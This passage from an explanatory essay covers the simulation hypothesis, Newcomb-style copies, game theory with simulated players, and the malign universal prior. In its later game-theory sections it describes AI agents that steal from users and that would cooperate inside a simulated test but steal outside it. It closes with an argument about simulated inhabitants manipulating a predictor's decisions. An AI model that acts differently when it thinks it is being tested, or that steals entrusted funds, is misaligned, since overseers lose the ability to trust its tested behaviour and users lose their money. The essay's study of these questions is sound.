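A cubic pattern would be much more informative, but it would only be evidence of a grid, which need not belong to a computer, because space at the base level might be grainy too. Beane and colleagues add that a field with a preferred direction could also make physics differ between directions, though it would not obviously produce a cubic pattern. They argue that simulators with finite resources can't make the grid spacing zero, so in principle the inhabitants can always hope to discover them. The test relies more on how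 the simulators run the simulation than on the physics of their own universe, since it works only if they compute everything on a grid and don't interfere with what the inhabitants find.

Reports of "glitches in the Matrix" are weaker evidence still. Bostrom points out that people hallucinate, misremember and lie, so we should expect such reports whether or not we are simulated. Simulators could also correct a real glitch by editing the memory of whoever saw it, or by rerunning the simulation from an earlier point.

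### Does our physics leave enough energy?

If no possible computer could run a world like ours, we would not need to look for traces of one. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, tries to show that no computer in a universe with our physics could run such a world. He first estimates the most information a region could contain, using a limit from black hole physics that depends on the region's size and energy. He then multiplies the number of bits by the least energy needed to erase one, which is proportional to temperature. At 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, erasing a bit takes at least about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules.

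| What the simulators compute | Bits | Energy to store them once | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe, in the finest detail physics allows | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 9 × 10¹⁰¹ joules | The visible universe contains about 3 × 10⁷¹ joules |
| The Earth, in the same detail | 10⁷⁵ | 3 × 10⁵² joules | About what one would get by converting a whole globular star cluster into energy |
| The Earth, in the detail that neutrino detectors have probed | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ | 4 × 10²⁸ joules | The Sun's output in two minutes |

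Vazza argues that the simulation in the last row would run too slowly, even though its requirements look feasible. Neutrinos with energies of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts pass through the whole planet before reaching a detector at the South Pole. He concludes that the simulation must resolve the entire Earth down to their wavelength, 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ centimetres, and must advance in steps of 4 × 10⁻³² seconds. Even a black hole, which he takes to be the fastest computer that physics permits, would need about one million to one hundred million years to simulate one second.

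The inhabitants would not notice the delay, because their clocks and thoughts would slow down together. The delay therefore doesn't prove that we aren't simulated, though it gives simulators a strong reason not to run the simulation. Its length also depends heavily on the neutrinos. When Vazza tries a longer time step of 10⁻²⁰ seconds, about the shortest interval measured directly, one simulated second takes a few hours at most to compute, though the power required would still be astronomical.

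The main reply is that nobody had proposed this kind of simulation. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a summary of Edge and Brown's (2026) commentary on Vazza's paper, points out that Bostrom's ancestor-simulation has to produce only what people experience. When physicists detect a neutrino, the program has to supply a suitable reading at the detector, but it doesn't have to track the neutrino through the Earth's core. Vazza's coarse Earth takes about 4 × 10⁸² operations per simulated second, more than 10⁴⁶ times Bostrom's upper estimate for simulating the entire mental history of humankind.

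Vazza anticipates this reply. He accepts that his limits don't exclude a simulation of a single brain that hallucinates everything else. But many people who share a world have to agree about it, and he thinks that once they do experiments, the simulators will soon need a detailed model of the whole planet. The summary of the commentary calls this an assertion rather than an argument, and neither Vazza nor his critics estimate how much computation it would take to keep people's observations consistent. Bostrom's original paper made an exception for machines that people build to exploit microscopic processes and whose results they can check. When someone inside the simulation multiplies two large numbers on a computer and verifies the answer, the simulators have to get the answer right or tamper with the person's mind. Everything that the inhabitants compute and check therefore adds to the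 computation the simulators have to do.

Vazza's result also applies only to simulators who live under our physics, as he says. He generated a million imaginary universes by varying six constants, including the speed of light and the strength of gravity, each over 20 orders of magnitude. In some of them, simulators could run his coarse Earth in what counts as real time there, on a power budget modelled on a nuclear reactor's. He didn't examine whether these universes could support life. Vazza thinks we can't even begin to analyse universes with entirely different laws. For example, conscious creatures in the game *Pac-Man* would measure energy in Power Pellets and would never guess that the world outside had gravity or a third dimension.

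*Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) also assumes that an external programmer faces the same computational limits as we do. This is reasonable if the simulators are our own descendants, because they would live under base-level physics and, on Bostrom's story, would copy their own past. It is much less reasonable if the simulators could be anyone.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks this is also a problem for Bostrom. He observes in *On whether we’re living in a simulation* that any universe our descendants simulate has to fit inside a computer in ours, so it will presumably take fewer bits to describe than ours does. By the same reasoning, whoever simulates us lives in a universe bigger than the one we see, so they wouldn't be our descendants. Bostrom can answer that distant galaxies may not be simulated in detail, in which case the universe we see is smaller than it looks.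 Aaronson finds this answer metaphysically confusing and thinks it takes away the argument's original simplicity.

### Could a computer follow our laws at all?

Energy limits depend on the constants of nature, but a limit on what any computer can calculate might seem to apply in every universe. The standard model of a computer is the Turing machine, which has a tape as long as the calculation requires, a head that reads and writes symbols on it one at a time, and a finite table of rules. According to the physical Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine could simulate any physical process, given enough time.

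Aaronson thinks science could hope to learn little about simulation beyond whether a computer could reproduce the final theory of physics to any desired accuracy, at least in its probabilities, given a complete description of the initial state. He believes it could, because discoveries about black holes and quantum gravity suggest that a finite region holds a finite amount of information. Practical obstacles remain. For example, the weak nuclear force treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, and putting such a theory on a grid introduces an unwanted extra symmetry. One way around this is to simulate a world with an additional dimension that has the desired theory on its boundary.

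Wolpert (2025), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, uses the physical Church–Turing thesis to prove that we could be in a computer simulation, and even that we could be running it ourselves. The program would then have to contain a full description of itself. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that a finite program can use its own complete text, so this doesn't require an endless series of descriptions, each containing another. The simplest such programs print their own source code.

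To see how self-simulation might work, suppose a universe runs for ten billion steps before its inhabitants switch on a computer that runs the same universe from the beginning. The inner universe advances one step for every thousand outside. After another ten trillion steps, the inner universe's inhabitants reach the same point in their history and switch on the same computer. The levels never end, but only a finite number of them have started at any time. People at different levels live identical lives, so someone about to press the switch, like Dr. Evil, could not tell which copy they were.

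In this special case, the outer universe is our own, so it must have exactly our physics. It also needs enough memory, and a part of a finite universe will generally be too small to store the whole. If someone else is simulating us, which is the more ordinary possibility, the outer universe needs only a powerful enough computer. Wolpert's result is about what is possible, not how likely either case is.

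Mir Faizal and co-authors reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. They argued that physics contains undecidable questions, which no algorithm can answer, and that our universe therefore can't be a simulation. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that this confuses running a process with predicting everything about it. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive, illustrates the difference. No algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. Yet a laptop can run any finite pattern step by step.

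To rule out a simulation, one would have to show that nature solves an undecidable problem to get from one moment to the next, an ability computer scientists call hypercomputation. The reply adds that the Church–Turing thesis prevents anyone from building a hypercomputer, but this is circular if the question is whether physics obeys the thesis. The reply is correct, though, that nobody has observed hypercomputation in nature, and undecidable questions about the distant future don't show that it occurs.

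Even discovering hypercomputation would not prove that our universe isn't simulated. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff believe that uncomputable physics affects our neurons and produces consciousness. Aaronson doesn't believe them, but he argues that even if they were right, a larger universe might also have uncomputable physics, which its inhabitants could use to simulate ours. "What, after all, is the halting problem to God?" he writes, referring to the best-known undecidable problem. So the argument from undecidability also requires that machines in the outer universe can compute no more than Turing machines can.

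An earlier claim of this kind made the narrower assumption that simulators would use ordinary computers. In 2017 Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin published evidence that such computers can't efficiently simulate certain quantum systems, and some newspapers reported it as proof that we aren't simulated. Bostrom replies that simulators could use quantum computers. Aaronson answered the newspapers in the title of *Because you asked*, writing that the hypothesis "has not been falsified; remains unfalsifiable".

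### Simple laws as a clue

Christiano uses a thought experiment to explore what the laws of physics might reveal about the simulators' reasons. He imagines a civilisation that survives for a very long time and finishes physics. It learns that a Turing machine with 22 internal states could produce everything in its universe. If the machine used two symbols, the simplest case, its rule table would have 44 entries and fit in fewer than 300 bits.

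The members of this civilisation didn't grow up with Turing machines and don't find them especially natural. They have simulated an astronomical number of other civilisations and studied the kinds of computer science those civilisations invent. Perhaps one in a million uses something equivalent to a Turing machine to define a universal prior, the rule from the previous section that gives shorter programs more weight. Turing machines therefore seem to them an accident of other civilisations' intellectual history, yet their own laws of physics are remarkably short when written as a program for one. They take this as a clue that they exist inside a prior that somebody elsewhere is using to make predictions.

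The strength of the clue is a Bayes factor:

The laws of physics can be evidence about whether we are in someone's prior, depending on how short they are when written as a Turing machine. To measure the strength of this evidence, we divide the probability of laws this short if we are in someone's prior by their probability if we are not. A ratio above 1 would favor the hypothesis that we are in someone's prior.

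The numerator is easier to estimate. Suppose one predictor in a million uses Turing machines. In a prior based on Turing machines, most inhabited universes, counted by weight, have laws about as short as laws that allow life can be. If we put that share at one half and assume that other languages hardly ever produce such laws, the numerator is half of one millionth, or 5 × 10⁻⁷. Leaving out the one-in-a-million factor would make the evidence look a million times stronger than it is.

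Nobody knows the denominator, so the next table uses several values for it, assuming someone starts with a 1% credence in being inside a prior.

| Chance of laws this short if we are not in a prior | Bayes factor | New credence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 500,000 | 99.98% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 500 | 83% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 10⁻³ | 0.0005 | 0.0005% |

The same discovery could make the civilisation almost certain that it is in a prior or almost certain that it isn't. Its members get a large factor only if the laws are much shorter as a Turing machine than in rival languages. If the laws took about 300 bits in every reasonable language, anything that favours simple universes would explain them. Someone who accepts UDASSA, for example, already expects short laws even if there are no simulators. If the laws took 300 bits as a Turing machine but 800 in every language that the civilisation finds natural,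 a general preference for simplicity would explain them poorly.

Such a gap is possible in principle. The length of a translator between two languages limits how much their descriptions of the same laws can differ in length, but Christiano thinks even a simple translator would be much longer than the laws of the simplest inhabited universes. The choice of language was a problem for UDASSA, but it makes this inference possible, because a predictor's arbitrary choice could detectably affect the laws.

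The civilisation also needs to know how often such laws occur in universes that exist for other reasons, which its research can't establish. It can count how many simulated civilisations invent Turing machines, but the only universes it has observed are its own and the ones it built, whose laws it chose. Christiano himself doesn't treat the clue as decisive. His civilisation can't tell a Turing machine from another simple structure that behaves the same way.

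The inference also depends on the simulators' purpose. Beane and colleagues suggest that future physicists might simulate universes to explore the roughly 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions that string theory may allow. People in one of those universes might well find arbitrary-looking constants, and the physicists remark that a simulated universe fits badly with the hope for a simple and beautiful final theory. Christiano's civilisation, however, treats simple laws as a sign of simulation. Both groups could be right about the simulators they have in mind, but simple laws and messy laws can't both raise the overall probability that we are simulated, because if finding one raises it, finding the other must lower it.

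The inference assumes that somebody in the outer universe uses a prior of this kind and prefers a particular sort of programming language, but it assumes nothing about that universe's energy or constants. We can't yet apply it to ourselves because we don't know the complete laws or the starting state of our universe, so we have no shortest program to compare across languages. Christiano doubts that a Turing machine would be the simplest description of our physics.

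### A constant that simulators like

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, proposed a different kind of evidence in a discussion with Christiano. The fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism, is about 1/137, and physicists have measured it to roughly ten digits. Kosoy argues that if someone explained its exact value by showing that it is the one simulators like to simulate, it would be rational for an artificial intelligence to reason about the world by reasoning about simulators.

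She distinguishes this from the familiar idea that the constant has its value because life requires it. Unsimulated observers also need a universe that permits life, so finding a value in the permitted range has a Bayes factor of about 1. A theory of simulators' preferences could make the evidence more informative by predicting where in that range the value falls.

Suppose a physical constant could take any of a billion distinguishable values that permit life, all equally likely if nobody chose one. Suppose also that a theory of what simulators want predicts a single value, and it is the one we observe. If the theory is certain to be true of any simulators, the Bayes factor in favor of simulation is a billion. If the theory has only a 1% chance of being true of them, the factor is still about ten million, and few scientific observations provide evidence that strong.

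But the theorist would have to derive the simulators' preference without using the constant's known value. Otherwise, anyone who knew ten digits of it and was free to invent motives could make up simulators who like 1/137.036. The match would also be much weaker evidence if an ordinary physical theory predicted the same digits, because the value would then be just as likely in an unsimulated universe. Kosoy's example describes what good evidence from physics would look like, but nobody yet has a theory of simulators' preferences that predicts any constant.

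### What no experiment inside could detect

Simulators who wanted us to know could tell us. Bostrom imagines a window that pops up in front of someone and announces that they live in a computer simulation, with a link for more information. Aaronson says he would take notice if the Windows error screen appeared across the sky. We have no comparable way to establish that we are *not* simulated, because a good enough simulation would look the same as an unsimulated universe.

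*A Relative Church-Turing-Deutsch Thesis from Special Relativity and Undecidability* (2022) argues that a simulated mind can't compute certain facts about how its simulation works, and it conjectures that no general procedure could prove that our universe is a simulation. Even if the conjecture is true, we could still have evidence that we are simulated, because an observation counts as evidence if it is more likely in a simulation than outside one. For example, a pop-up window announcing that we are simulated would convince most people who could rule out a hallucination or a prank.

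Some facts about a simulation don't affect anything its inhabitants observe, so no observation can be evidence about them. For example, if the simulators paused the computer for a thousand years or moved the program to another machine, the inhabitants would carry on without noticing. The inhabitants also can't tell whether their simulators live at the base level or in another simulation.

For people who wonder whether their choices feed a prediction, the most important hidden fact is how the simulators read out the universe's states. Christiano's civilisation might learn every rule by which its world develops and still not learn this, because a Turing machine that makes predictions can have a separate output tape, which it writes to and never reads. That tape has no effect on the tapes where the inhabitants live.

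Machines that differ only in their output can simulate the same world. Suppose a machine has ten internal states and reads two work tapes and one input tape, each showing a 0 or a 1. It can then be in 10 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 80 situations, and in each one it can write a 0 on the output tape, write a 1, or write nothing. That makes 3⁸⁰, or more than 10³⁸, machines with the same work-tape rules, which produce the same history and the same inhabitants when they receive the same input. One of them never outputs anything, and another outputs a 0 wherever a third outputs a 1. A physicist in any of these worlds would get the same result from every experiment, so the Bayes factor between any two of the machines is exactly 1, meaning the experiments give no evidence for one over the other.

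The physicist may still think some of these machines are more likely than others, for instance because their output rules are shorter to describe. But that preference would have to come from the physicist's prior, and no later measurement could correct it.

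## Could I be the copy a predictor runs?

The chooser in Newcomb's problem knows that the prediction determines whether the opaque box holds $1,000,000, but usually doesn't know how the predictor makes it. In November 2005, Aaronson argued in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* that a reliable predictor would have to run a copy of the chooser. If he is right, someone looking at the two boxes may be that copy. If they are, their choice has an ordinary causal effect on what the opaque box holds, because the predictor decides whether to fill it only after the copy has chosen.

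Aaronson argues that people can base a decision on anything they remember. He imagines a chooser who recalls a summer camp, a smug counsellor and a forbidden candy bar, counts 27 letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", and takes one box because 27 is odd. To forecast this, the predictor needs the chooser's memories and has to follow the same train of thought. Aaronson calls the task "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can do it reliably could predict everything else about you. He counts anything with that ability as another copy of you. Neal had written up the same idea about twenty years earlier, but the journal *Mind* rejected his paper.

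Readers of Aaronson's post objected that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, which may depend on a small part of the brain. If his solution became famous, the predictor could find out whether the chooser had read it and agreed. That would work for many people, but not for someone who chooses by counting letters. In his later paper, Neal argues that an accuracy like 99.99% would take a detailed simulation rather than statistical patterns, since a stray memory or a broken pencil lead can change someone's mind. Nobody knows whether such a simulation of a human is possible. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, but it's unclear whether thought depends on details that fine. A program on a digital computer, however, would be easy to copy.

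### The threshold of 1/1001

Suppose the predictor scans the chooser, runs one copy, fills the opaque box according to what the copy does, and then lets the original choose. The copy and the original have the same evidence, and both want the original to get as much money as possible. Aaronson later described them, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), as "tethered together" by common interests. A causal decision theorist who doesn't know whether they are the copy or the original can work out what each choice would cause.

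| The chooser is | The other one takes | Original gets if the chooser takes one box | Original gets if the chooser takes both | Gain from taking one box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | One box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000 |
| The original | Both boxes | $0 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| The copy | One box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| The copy | Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

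The gain depends on who the chooser is, but not on what the other one does. If p is the chooser's credence in being the copy, the expected gain from taking one box is

p × $1,000,000 − (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,001,000 − $1,000.

The expected gain is positive when p exceeds 1,000/1,001,000, or 1/1,001. The threshold is low because the copy's choice affects a million dollars and the original's affects only a thousand. Neal sets p at one half, which gives an expected gain of $499,500. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post by a mathematics student, reaches the same conclusion and gives the approach its name.

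The copy chooses before the predictor fills the box, and the original's choice never affects the box, so none of this involves backward causation. Evidential decision theory also recommends taking one box, with a gain of about $999,000 for a nearly perfect predictor. That is twice the gain under causal decision theory, because taking one box is also evidence that the other chooser does the same.

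### Changing the assumptions

The copy may not care about the original. The simulation will probably end soon after the choice, and the copy never gets to spend any money. Neal points out that a chooser who would be indifferent to the original if they were the copy should decide as if they were the original, so causal decision theory tells them to take both boxes. He finds such indifference bizarre, because who a person is changes from minute to minute, and someone who cared only about their present self would have no reason to care about their future self either. The comparison is imperfect, since the original is not what the copy will become. But the copy doesn't need to care much. At even odds of being the copy, taking one box is better as long as the copy values a dollar for the original at more than a tenth of a cent. (Elga's Dr. Evil case needs the opposite motive, since the threat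 there works only on someone who cares what happens to the duplicate.)

A predictor that relies on statistics doesn't run a copy of the chooser, so p is zero and, under causal decision theory, the chooser should take both boxes. The same is true if the predictor proves what the chooser will do by analysing how they reason, unless the analysis itself amounts to a mind that could wonder who it is. Neal would also take both boxes if the predictor's simulation weren't conscious, because a conscious chooser would know they weren't the simulated one.

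The causal theorist's advice can therefore differ for two predictors with the same record. One-boxers may take this as a sign that copying is irrelevant, since people who take one box do well against both. Neal thinks the difference should matter, because the chooser could be the one filling the box only if the predictor runs a copy. His position is consistent, but it means the copy argument doesn't support one-boxing against every predictor.

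If a chooser is unsure of the predictor's method, even a slight suspicion that it runs a copy of them can make taking one box better. Let q be the probability they assign to the predictor running a copy, before they consider which observer they are. Under SSA, with only observers who have the chooser's evidence in the reference class, their credence in being the copy is q/2, so taking one box is better when q exceeds about 0.2%. Under SIA, the credence is q/(1 + q), so taking one box is better when q exceeds 0.1%.

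Running more copies makes the chooser more likely to be one of them, but it can also make each copy less likely to determine the prediction. Suppose the predictor runs 999 copies and bases its prediction on one picked at random. The chooser should be 99.9% confident of being a copy, but each copy has only a 1 in 999 chance of determining what goes into the box. Taking one box then has an expected benefit of $1,000 and an expected cost of $1, the same ratio as with one copy.

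Neal considers a predictor that runs three copies and follows the majority. If the other two copies agree, a copy's choice makes no difference. Someone who is sure that all the others will take one box therefore has no reason to do the same, and could earn the original an extra $1,000 by taking both. If everyone reasoned this way, the box would be empty. Neal's answer is to randomise. If each chooser takes one box with probability x, the other two copies split with probability 2x(1 − x), and the chooser is indifferent when

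3/4 × 2x(1 − x) × $1,000,000 = 1/4 × $1,000.

One solution is x ≈ 0.99983, which means taking both boxes about one time in 6,000. On average, this earns the original eight cents more than always taking one box. Neal uses this trivial gain to show that we shouldn't treat the original and the copies as one person who must always choose alike.

With three copies, causal decision theory also permits a much worse outcome. Anyone who expects all the others to take both boxes can't change the majority alone, so they should take both too. If everyone expects this, the original leaves with $1,000.

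Finally, the chooser might be told that they are the original. If the predictor would tell the copy the same thing, the message gives no evidence about which one they are. If only the original is told, p falls to zero and causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes. If the copy, without that information, took one box, the original would then leave with $1,001,000.

### Visible boxes and lost coin tosses

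In transparent Newcomb, the chooser can see into both boxes, and the predictor puts the million in the large one only if it expects the chooser to take that box alone on seeing it full. By ordinary causal or evidential reasoning, the chooser should take both boxes, since the money is already visible. But to test what someone would do on seeing a full box, a predictor that runs copies has to show the copy a full box. The copy therefore always sees one, while the original sees one only if the copy left the $1,000 in the other box. Under either SSA or SIA, a chooser who sees a full box should then be at least 50% confident of being the copy, and should take only the large box.

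The predictor could instead show the copy an empty large box and fill the real one if the copy still leaves the $1,000. By the same reasoning, someone who sees $1,000 and an empty box should walk away with nothing, so it matters which situation the predictor tests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the related point that when a predictor reveals its predictions, what matters is how the agent would respond to each thing it could learn, and a powerful predictor can sometimes control the agent by choosing what to reveal.

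Counterfactual mugging works similarly. The predictor asks for $100 if its coin lands heads, and on tails it pays $10,000 to someone who would have paid on heads. Suppose it runs a copy only on tails, and makes the copy believe that the coin landed heads. Someone who hears the request is then either the original, who would lose $100 by paying, or the copy, who would earn the original $10,000 by paying. Paying has a positive expected gain if the probability of being the copy is above 1/101. At even odds, the expected gain is $4,950, the same value that an updateless agent assigns, before the toss, to the policy of paying.

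### What if the predictor wants the opposite?

A copy can't check how the predictor will use its choice, and the rule it has heard may not be the one the predictor follows. Suppose the predictor is filling a box for an anti-Newcomb problem, in which it puts in the million only if the chooser would take *both* boxes in the ordinary problem. In that case, the copy helps the original by taking both.

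The chooser therefore needs a prior over the possible uses of their choice, as well as a credence in being a copy. Let a be the credence in being an ordinary Newcomb copy and b the credence in being an anti-Newcomb copy. The expected gain from taking one box becomes

(a − b) × $1,000,000 − (1 − a − b) × $1,000.

If a is 40% and b is 10%, taking one box gains $299,500 on average. If both are 25%, the two possibilities cancel and taking one box loses $500 on average, though the chooser is still 50% confident of being a copy.

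The objection is weak for someone who has watched the predictor play hundreds of ordinary games. They have good evidence about how it uses its forecasts and no evidence of an anti-Newcomb game, so a should be much larger than b. The objection is a serious problem for someone who merely suspects that they are simulated and has no idea why, because they can't assume that the simulators will reward the choice that looks cooperative from inside the simulation.

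Neal also mentions, but sets aside, the worry that there may be no original and no money at all. This wouldn't reverse the advice, because a possibility in which nobody gains or loses from the choice gives no reason to prefer either option. The chooser can decide by considering the remaining possibilities.

### Theories that don't need a copy

Evidential decision theory already recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is accurate enough, so believing that one may be a copy matters more to an evidential agent in counterfactual mugging. There, the agent keeps the $100 unless it believes it may be a copy, in which case it pays, for the same reason as the causal theorist.

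An updateless agent pays in either case. It needs only a link between its policy and the forecast, regardless of whether the prediction came from a conscious copy or a proof, or whether a copy would care about the original. A predictor that looked only at the chooser's age might not provide that link. The updateless agent also takes both boxes after learning that it is the original, provided the predictor tested only an uninformed copy, because the policy "one box normally, both if I learn that I'm the original" then earns $1,001,000. If the predictor instead forecasts what the agent will do after learning that it is the original, the agent takes one box.

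The copy argument lets causal decision theorists reach some of the same answers as updateless theory while keeping their own theory, but they have to make assumptions about consciousness and about what copies care about. Updateless theory avoids these assumptions, but it sometimes requires an agent to pay even when the agent is certain that paying can no longer benefit anyone.

### A button that creates copies

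In Newcomb's problem, the predictor decides whether to run a copy, but the forum post *Simulation argument meets decision theory* describes a case in which the chooser decides. A woman can press "sim" for $10 or "not sim" for $9. If she presses "sim", a computer creates 1,000 copies of her, each of whom seems to face the same choice. A copy gets $2 for pressing "sim" and $1 for pressing "not sim", and neither button creates more copies. Everyone knows the rules and wants only money for herself. Which button should someone in this position press?

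Under causal decision theory, she should press "sim", because it pays a dollar more whether she is the original or a copy. Under evidential reasoning, she should press "not sim". If she presses "sim", the original and all 1,000 copies press it, so she is almost certainly a copy. Her expected payment is (10 + 1,000 × 2)/1,001, or about $2.01. If she presses "not sim", there are no copies, so she must be the original and gets $9.

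One reply to the post favours pressing "sim" because doing so lowers her expected payment only by making her unsure whether she is the original. Erasing everyone's evidence of global warming would likewise lower their expectation of a catastrophe without making one less likely. This seems right if the original cares only about the person at the first computer, who gets a dollar less by pressing "not sim" and gains only the assurance that she was never a copy. It is less clear if she thinks a copy would continue her life as much as the original would, because pressing "sim" would then give her 1,000 poorly paid futures.

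An updateless agent has to decide whose money counts before it can compare policies. The goal "money for me" is ambiguous because the agent doesn't yet know who "me" is. Pressing "sim" gives the original more money ($10 against $9) and raises the total paid to everyone ($2,010 against $9), but it lowers the average ($2.01 against $9).

Another reply reverses the incentives, so that copies earn a dollar more by pressing "not sim". Someone who expects to press "sim" is then probably a copy and should press "not sim", while someone who expects to press "not sim" is the original and should press "sim". A causal decision theorist can reach a stable choice only by randomising, with odds that make her equally likely to be the original or a copy. Under SIA, that means pressing "sim" once in 1,000 times. Under SSA, it means pressing it about half the time, because containing 1,000 copies doesn't make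 a world more likely.

### Players who can simulate each other

Newcomb's predictor follows a fixed rule. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) replace the predictor with a player who has interests of her own. She can give up a fixed amount of her payoff to learn exactly what the other player will do, and then choose her best response. They have AI agents in mind, since anyone with an agent's source code could run it. They assume that the agent can't tell whether it is in a simulation, or can't act differently if it is.

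Their main example is a trust game. Alice can let a company's AI manage her $100,000. If the AI cooperates, it earns $50,000, which she and the company split. If it steals, the company keeps all $150,000. Alice can also pay $7,000 to run the AI in a simulation first, in which case she trusts it only if it cooperated there. The table gives payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | AI cooperates | AI steals |
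|---|---|---|
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice simulates it first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the bottom row, the company gains by stealing whenever Alice trusts it, so she walks out and nobody earns anything. With that row, the game also has a better Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The AI steals 7% of the time, so the expected benefit of simulating it exactly equals the cost. Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly, so the company averages $25,000 whether its AI cooperates or steals. Alice averages $16,250.

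Kovařík and his co-authors prove that, apart from some cases involving ties, cheap enough simulation creates an equilibrium better for both players in a broad class of games where lack of trust is the only obstacle. When simulation gets cheaper, Alice still simulates five times in six, but the AI steals less. Simulation can also do harm. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, it can help only the simulator. In other games it can hurt both players. Suppose two people could start a profitable business, but one of them must then protect her share with a password. If her partner can simulate her and learn the password, she won't join, and both lose the profit.

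These results assume that simulation reveals the outcome of any random choice the AI makes. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) assumes that it reveals only the probabilities. In this version of the trust game, Alice gains $20,000 if the AI cooperates and loses $100,000 if it steals. Once she has paid for the simulation, she will trust any AI that cooperates at least five times in six. The company therefore has no reason to offer a more cooperative one, so Alice can't earn back the cost of simulating and walks out again. Simulation becomes useful if she can also trust the AI partially, risking less for a smaller profit. The AI then has to cooperate about 88% of the time to win her full trust, which leaves her enough profit to cover a small simulation cost.

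Agents can also jointly watch a simulation of themselves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) first let two agents watch one simulation of their game before they play. Agents who have seen the simulation know they are real, so they still defect. The paper then lets the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so on down, with a 1% chance at each level that no further simulation starts.

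Now every agent should be 99% confident of being simulated. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each real agent $1,000,000, mutual defection pays each $1,000, and defecting against a cooperator pays the defector $1,001,000. Suppose also that agents defect if they have seen any defection in the levels below. If the others follow this rule, defecting earns an agent an extra $1,000 if it is real and costs its real counterpart $999,000 if it is simulated. Cooperating is therefore better whenever the agent's credence in being simulated exceeds 1/1000.

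Kovarik and colleagues prove that the arrangement is strategically equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly, with the deepest simulation as the first round. Causal decision theorists can therefore cooperate without treating their choice as evidence about the other player's. The arrangement also has the drawbacks of repeated games, in which one player can hold the other to an unfair bargain by threatening to defect. SSA and SIA don't conflict here if the reference class contains only observers with the same evidence, because agents at different levels have watched different numbers of simulations, so no two have the same evidence when they act.

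When the original and the copy do have the same evidence, game theorists can treat them as one forgetful player. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) gives an example in which an AI agent can invest a user's money, which is worth 1 to it, or steal the money, which is worth 3. The user runs the agent once in a simulation and refuses to hire it if it steals there. An agent that could recognise the simulation would invest inside it, steal outside it, and get 3. An agent that can't tell must use the same probability of stealing, s, both times. Its expected payoff is

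(1 − s)² + 3s(1 − s) = 1 + s − 2s²,

which is highest when s is 1/4. The payoff is then 9/8, so the test removes most of what the agent could gain by stealing, but not all of it.

This is a game of imperfect recall, in which a player may forget what it knew or did earlier. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the policy that is best in advance from a "CDT equilibrium", where the player can't gain by changing its action once and otherwise following the same policy. The best policy is always an equilibrium, but other equilibria can pay far less. In one of the paper's examples, a player passes up to three identical exits and can't remember passing any. Leaving at the third exit pays 10, passing all three pays 1, and leaving earlier pays nothing. Always leaving at the first exit is an equilibrium, because a player who drives on once will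 leave at the next exit and still get nothing. Driving on with a probability of 20/27 at each exit pays about 1.83 on average. The three-copy version of Newcomb's problem also has a bad equilibrium. When everyone takes both boxes, no single chooser can improve the result, but the original would earn almost a million dollars more if they all took one box.

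## Could the inhabitants of a simulated universe steer another system's predictions?

If a program computes a universe with people in it, its output can depend on what those people do. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that some of them would notice this and try to exploit it. An agent elsewhere may be using the universal prior, which favours short programs, to forecast something important. A civilisation inside one of those programs could try to change the forecast and thereby influence the agent's decision. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains the argument's steps in more detail and adds examples.

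In this section, a predictor is an agent who bases decisions on the universal prior. The inhabitants reason as follows:

1. Our laws and starting state are simple, so a short program computes our universe and has some weight in the universal prior.
2. Predictors in other universes may use that prior to make decisions we care about.
3. Some part of our universe may be the output channel, the part whose states the program prints as its prediction.
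4. If we control that part, we can change what the program predicts, and so change those decisions.

For the first step, the inhabitants only need to work out the complete laws of their universe. They don't have to treat simple laws as evidence of simulators, because a short program has weight in the prior even if their universe also exists independently. Xu illustrates their motive with an admittedly contrived example in which a predictor wants to know which program to write and run next. The inhabitants would like the answer to be a program that serves their aims, or even one that contains them.

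The second step is complicated because nobody can compute the universal prior. Christiano has in mind a predictor who reasons about the prior without running the programs in it, as he explained in comments on Michael Cohen's critique, *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021). This predictor only imagines the inhabitants, so they affect its decision only if it correctly predicts what they would do. Christiano expects many people to disagree with him mainly about whether that gives the inhabitants a reason to act. If none of the inhabitants think it does, he says, the whole argument fails.

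In the version he considers most robust, the predictor simulates the early history of some civilisations to see whether they commit to such a plan. People deciding whether to commit might then be in one of those simulations, which gives them an ordinary causal reason to do it, as the copy has in Newcomb's problem.

### Guessing the output channel

Xu illustrates output channels with Conway's Game of Life. A program could compute the grid of cells and print the state of one particular cell at regular intervals. It could also print whether a certain pattern appears in a certain region, or whether the number of live cells is odd or even.

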